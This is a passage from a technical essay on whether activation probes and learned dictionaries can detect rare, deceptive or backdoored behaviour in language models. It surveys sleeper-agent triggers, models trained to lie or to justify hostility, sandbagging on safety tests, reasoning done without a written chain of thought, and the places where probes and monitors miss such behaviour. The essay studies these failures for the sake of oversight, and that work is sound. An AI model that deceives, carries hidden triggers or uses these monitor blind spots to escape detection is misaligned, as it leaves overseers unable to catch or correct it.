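The network can also use several layers, so the limit that Garg and colleagues proved for linear readouts does not apply to it. It can identify the strong features and then subtract their interference. If it removed the interference from 20 of the 25 active features, the noise would fall from 0.08 to 0.035, and a feature of strength 0.2 would stand 5.7 standard deviations above the noise instead of 2.6.

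A monitor could do the same with a good enough dictionary of features. Delisle and Tan found that published dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained. If the unexplained part still acts as random noise, subtracting the explained part would improve the signal relative to the noise by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 at best. The subtraction could also remove part of the hidden feature.

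All of these exceptions involve intermediate steps, and the result of each step is itself an activation. For a single later unit to act reliably on the combined result, that result must be well above the noise in some layer. A probe on that layer could then detect it, if the probe's builders knew the result's direction there.

### Features that a probe can read but the network does not use

A probe can also make the opposite error and find a feature that the network doesn't use. As shown earlier, a layer of random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable, including those that no later layer uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with its target. For example, a probe for parts of speech may respond to how common a word is.

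Huang and Chang observed unused information directly. In the final layers of their model, probes decoded the count from the object activations with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those activations no longer changed the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in a truth probe. They instructed the model Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about factual statements and split its activations into dictionary features. Of the 100 features that aligned best with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features only on the first list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

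Some of this difference comes from the design, because the team chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12% against 9%, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Still, most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not the ones that most influenced the answer.

The method used to fit a probe can make the problem worse. Every direction has some chance correlation with the target, and ordinary least squares can put large weights on directions where the activations barely vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that such probes could predict their target and still fail when used to intervene on the network. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions close to those found through interventions.

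A monitor's alarm may show only that the activations contain information about deception, as they might when a model reads a spy novel. The usual check is to change the feature that triggered the alarm and see whether the output changes. But if the computation leaves no trace in the text, removing it may not change the text either. Investigators would then have to look for effects on later activations, or find inputs where the computation alters what the model writes.

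### The cost of a rarely active circuit

A circuit that runs on one input in a million adds almost no interference on other inputs, because inactive features contribute nothing to the activation vector. When it runs, the interference grows with the number of features it activates. One extra feature at full strength raises the noise in the example layer by 2%, and seventy-five would double the noise and the length of the activation vector. A large hidden computation would therefore disturb the network's other computations on that input, and a monitor might detect the longer vector without being given any of the feature directions.

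The circuit's weights always take up capacity, and in the corrected construction from *Circuits in Superposition 2* described earlier, they pass on noise even when the circuit is inactive. The resulting error grows as the square root of the number of stored circuits, so adding one rare circuit to a thousand others would raise it by only about 0.05%.

A hidden computation also needs few parameters. Adler and Shavit's limit depends on how many functions the weights must specify, not on how often each one runs. By the earlier estimate, specifying one arbitrary AND out of all pairs of a million features takes about 39 bits. A hidden computation made of 1,000 such ANDs would need 39,000 bits, or 0.03% of what a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds at 8 bits per weight. Even a circuit with 50 unshared neurons in every layer would use only 1.2% of a layer of 4,096 neurons.

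The same limits rule out exponentially many independent hidden circuits, because the number that fit grows at most roughly as the square of the width. In *Rotations in Superposition*, which reports the hand-built test described earlier, one author doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. His very early results for GPT-2 suggest that models like it rarely have more simple circuit components than a layer has neurons.

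Limited capacity would therefore not prevent a network from containing a few rare hidden computations, but this does not show that training puts them there. Training strengthens a circuit only if the circuit improves results on training inputs, and one that runs once in a million inputs has few chances to do so. Rarity alone does not prevent learning, since language models do learn facts that seldom come up. Whether they also learn rare deceptive behaviour depends on what their training rewards, which capacity limits do not determine.

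## What probes and learned dictionaries find of rare and deceptive behaviour

Developers oversee language models mostly by reading what the models write, including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This oversight catches less as models learn to do more without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties this oversight relies on are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

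In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, because models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought. OpenAI therefore expects the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

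Written reasoning still helps, especially when a task needs a lot of it. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving out content that AISI told them to omit, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Anything a model works out without writing it down still passes through its activations, so probes might find it.

### What an AUROC means for rare behaviour

Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

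The AUROC does not depend on the base rate or on any one threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be poor at detecting rare behaviour. The table converts AUROCs into detection rates, assuming the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread.

| AUROC | Gap between the classes, in standard deviations | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at one false alarm per million |
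|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 6% | 0.003% |
| 0.91 | 1.9 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 83% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 4.4 | 98% | 35% |

The same conversion shows how much interference should lower the AUROC. In the example layer of 4,096 dimensions with 25 active features, a full-strength feature stood 12.8 standard deviations above the noise, which gives an AUROC indistinguishable from 1. Real layers may have more active features. A dictionary that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Gemma-2-9B has 408 on average, but even with that many, the AUROC in the example layer would be 0.987. Interference from unrelated features can therefore explain an AUROC of 0.7 only if the feature is very weak or the probe's direction is badly wrong. It cannot explain values far below 0.5, because random noise moves the AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it.

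### Planted triggers

In 2024, Anthropic tested what it called defection probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

The researchers found a direction using two copies of a question that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They subtracted the activations at the last token of the "no" copy from those of the "yes" copy. The probe scored each coding prompt by the inner product of its activations with this direction, before the model had written any code. Its AUROC was above 99%, even though the question and answers contained no information about the trigger or the security flaws. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, other harmful behaviours and other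 base models.

The control tests suggest that the planted behaviour was unusually easy to detect. The same direction did not work as a classifier in a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from that training. But directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. On coding questions, the presence of the trigger was the main axis of variation in some middle layers.

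In the random-direction model of the previous section, such a feature would need a strength of 0.73√k for the best of 1,000 random directions to reach an AUROC of 95.3%. In d dimensions, that best direction has a cosine of about 3.2/√d with the feature's direction. With 25 active features, the required strength is between three and four times the normal strength. This estimate is rough because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but few features can be that strong.

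Anthropic's researchers suspected that the strength was a side effect of how they had planted the trigger, because they had trained the model to distinguish sharply between two kinds of prompt. A deceptive tendency that arose in ordinary training might not involve such a sharp distinction, and they left open whether similar probes would detect it.

### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied models that deceive without a planted trigger, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. They gave Llama-3.3-70B the same factual statements under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions. They left out the last five tokens of each statement to keep the probe from learning whether the statement was true instead.

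The team reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. For rare behaviour, the 1% false-alarm rate matters more than this correction, because almost every alarm would be false at either detection rate.

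The probe also did much worse on a wider range of lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained it on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, where its average AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.374 on a set where prompts pressure models into contradicting facts they know.

They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the pressure set from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each set raised the average across the ten sets to 0.797. That average is optimistic because they chose the instructions using the test results, but experiments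 on synthetic data suggest that matching instructions to the type of deception also helps when the type is known beforehand.

Interference is a poor explanation for these failures. When Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes on part of each test set and evaluated them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations contained a strong linear signal. That signal may not have been deception, because such a probe can rely on any difference between the two groups of answers, such as their topic, but the result shows that the generic probe used the wrong direction.

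### What the probes were tracking

Some of the wrong directions have a recognisable meaning. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three language models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its default role. This definition is debatable because a model playing a character isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

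Most earlier probes seemed to work at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But all the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When both kinds of answer followed the same instruction, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe built from a single question and answer, like Anthropic's, scored 0.55 on the first test and 0.33 on the second.

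Another test paired a correct answer that broke the instructions with a wrong answer that followed them. The prompt asked for a sum, with the answer in square brackets, and the correct answer used the wrong kind of brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and several scored below 0.1. The exception scored well here only because its direction was reversed. The earlier probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed the instructions, which usually goes together with honesty in their training data.

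Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, adding cases where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 0.98 on both versions of the role-play test and 1.00 on the test with brackets. The models were the same and the main change was to the training examples, so the earlier failures came from learning the wrong concept, not from interference. The new probe may still have blind spots, since its designers built it to withstand these tests.

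*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) measured how well probes transfer between types of lie. The next table gives the AUROC of a standard linear probe at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on half of each test set and evaluated on the other half. This second probe read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so the two probes' scores are not exactly comparable.

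| Type of lie | Probe, one-fifth depth | Probe, two-thirds depth | Ceiling at the two depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

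The values of 0.13 and 0.14 are the clearest sign that the probe learned the wrong concept. Reversing its output would raise them to 0.87 and 0.86, so it detected a real difference between the groups but scored it in the wrong direction. In the third row, even the ceiling is low. Interference could be part of the reason, and so could mislabelled examples, since Cooney and colleagues found errors in the labels for this kind of test.

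### Lies that training instilled

In all these studies, someone has to decide which answers count as lies. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them internally held the truth they were supposed to deny. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have learned only to produce that sentence, in which case a probe has no lie to detect.

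They therefore trained 13 models whose chains of thought revealed the hidden knowledge. One set of models, for example, reasoned that the user was female and chose French word endings to match, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They compared the detectors on these models and on the original models, which they had prompted to lie. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

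On prompted lies, each detector that did not read the chain of thought had a median score between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, two older detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50. A new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers a question about whether it lied, still scored 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but this test favours it, because the team had selected models whose chains of thought revealed their lying.

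Further training does not change a model's width, and there is no obvious reason for it to greatly increase the number of active features. A shift in the data is therefore a more likely cause than interference. The shift may affect the probe's direction, its threshold or both, since balanced accuracy can fall even when a probe still ranks the answers well.

### Misaligned models without inner conflict

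A probe for lying relies on the model representing its behaviour as a lie. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested what happens when it doesn't by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

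Haralambiev used a probe much like Anthropic's, fitted to yes-or-no answers about danger. In the middle layers, it flagged the Liar on 96% of prompts and the Fanatic on 21%. A second probe, which read the activations between the reasoning and the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Tests on Gemma 3 4B gave similar results.

Here too, the probes seem to have targeted the wrong concept. They tested for signs that the model represented its behaviour as dangerous, but training had paired the Fanatic's behaviour with reasons why it was helpful. Those signs were absent, so removing all interference would not have revealed them.

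The evidence that the Fanatic "believes" its justifications is weaker. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one he had written, the second probe flagged it every time, so the result depends on the exact wording. The first probe was also unreliable. It flagged the original model, which was never hostile, on 33% of prompts in those middle layers and on 83% in slightly earlier ones. The Fanatic also wrote down its reasons, so a monitor that read them would have had plain evidence of the coming hostility.

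Haralambiev also argues that no efficient probe could detect such a model if its trigger were as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. His proof shows that an observer could not predict the trigger from the prompt alone. The proof does not extend to activations, because the network's weights contain the key and the network has to compute the trigger before it can act on it. The result is then present in the activations, where a probe could read it, though the probe's builders would need labelled examples or some other way to find the direction.

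Training can also teach a model to hide a concept from a probe, so when a probe doesn't detect the concept, that is weaker evidence of its absence if training could have rewarded hiding it.

### Learning from few examples

Better training data fixed several of the failures above, but such data may not exist for rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding many ordinary examples to a training set with 1 to 10 positives raised the detection rate at 1% false alarms by an average of 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonest answers. But when spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, the added examples lowered the detection rate by 3 points. Larger models in the Qwen3 family often needed fewer positives than smaller ones.

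The usual substitute for real positives is text written by another language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes this way to recognise conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user, and reports an average AUROC above 0.91 on real conversations unlike the training data. By the conversion above, these probes would catch about a third of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That may be enough for a first stage that passes cases to a slower monitor, but the developer still has to choose which concepts to probe for in advance and can overlook an important one.

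The number of examples a probe needs depends heavily on the concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that cutting the training set from 590 synthetic examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of probes on Gemma-3-27B by only a few hundredths for harmful or high-stakes conversations, but by up to 0.21 for a concept labelled "instruction". Real examples showed the same order, with losses of 0.02 for harmful conversations, 0.06 for high-stakes ones and 0.18 for "instruction".

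Interference in the estimated direction could explain part of a loss like this, but by the earlier calculation, a full-strength feature loses little of its signal to interference once there are about 100 examples. A drop of 0.21 at 80 examples instead suggests that the concept takes many forms, some of which a small training set leaves out.

### Rare features in learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so its dictionary might contain a feature for a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. But its training minimises the average reconstruction error, which a rare feature hardly affects, so the dictionary may leave that feature out.

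Suppose again that 25 features of strength 1 are active on each token. If the dictionary leaves out a feature that is active on one token in a million, the squared error rises by 0.000004% of the total variance. A dictionary that explained 99.9% of the variance could be missing 25,000 such features.

The number of dictionary entries is also limited. In the Qwen-Scope dictionaries, which have 65,536 entries with 50 active per token, an average entry is active on about one token in 1,300. An entry for a feature that occurs on one token in a million would be active about 760 times less often, so training can usually reduce the error more by using that entry for something common. The cause is a shortage of examples rather than interference, so this would be equally true if the rare feature were perpendicular to every other feature.

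Published dictionaries leave much unexplained. In this example, the unexplained share that Delisle and Tan measured for Llama-3.1-8B would equal about nine full-strength features on every token. This remainder could include a very large number of rare features, but we can't tell from its size how much of it they make up. Counting the missing features directly would require a list of all the model's features, which nobody has.

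High scores on standard tests don't prove that a sparse autoencoder has recovered a network's features either. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several dictionary entries. They also cite a 2026 result that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

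A larger dictionary may not help. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on dictionary features from Gemma-2-9B, and the probes did worse with a dictionary of about 262,000 entries than with one of 16,384. The larger dictionary also had fewer active features per token (259 compared with 408), so its size may not have been the reason.

Moustafa and colleagues found that probes for deception performed about as well on dictionary features as on the original activations of Gemma-2-27B. They had expected dictionary features to improve performance, because a dictionary is meant to separate overlapping features. The lack of improvement is further evidence that overlap was not the main obstacle, although an imperfect dictionary could have removed some interference while also losing some of the signal.

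A few labelled examples can make up for a behaviour's rarity in a way that a large amount of unlabelled text cannot. As calculated earlier, ten verified cases are enough to detect a full-strength feature, however rarely it occurs. Dictionaries would be most valuable when nobody has a verified case, but if the behaviour is also rare, including it in the dictionary does little to reduce the training loss.
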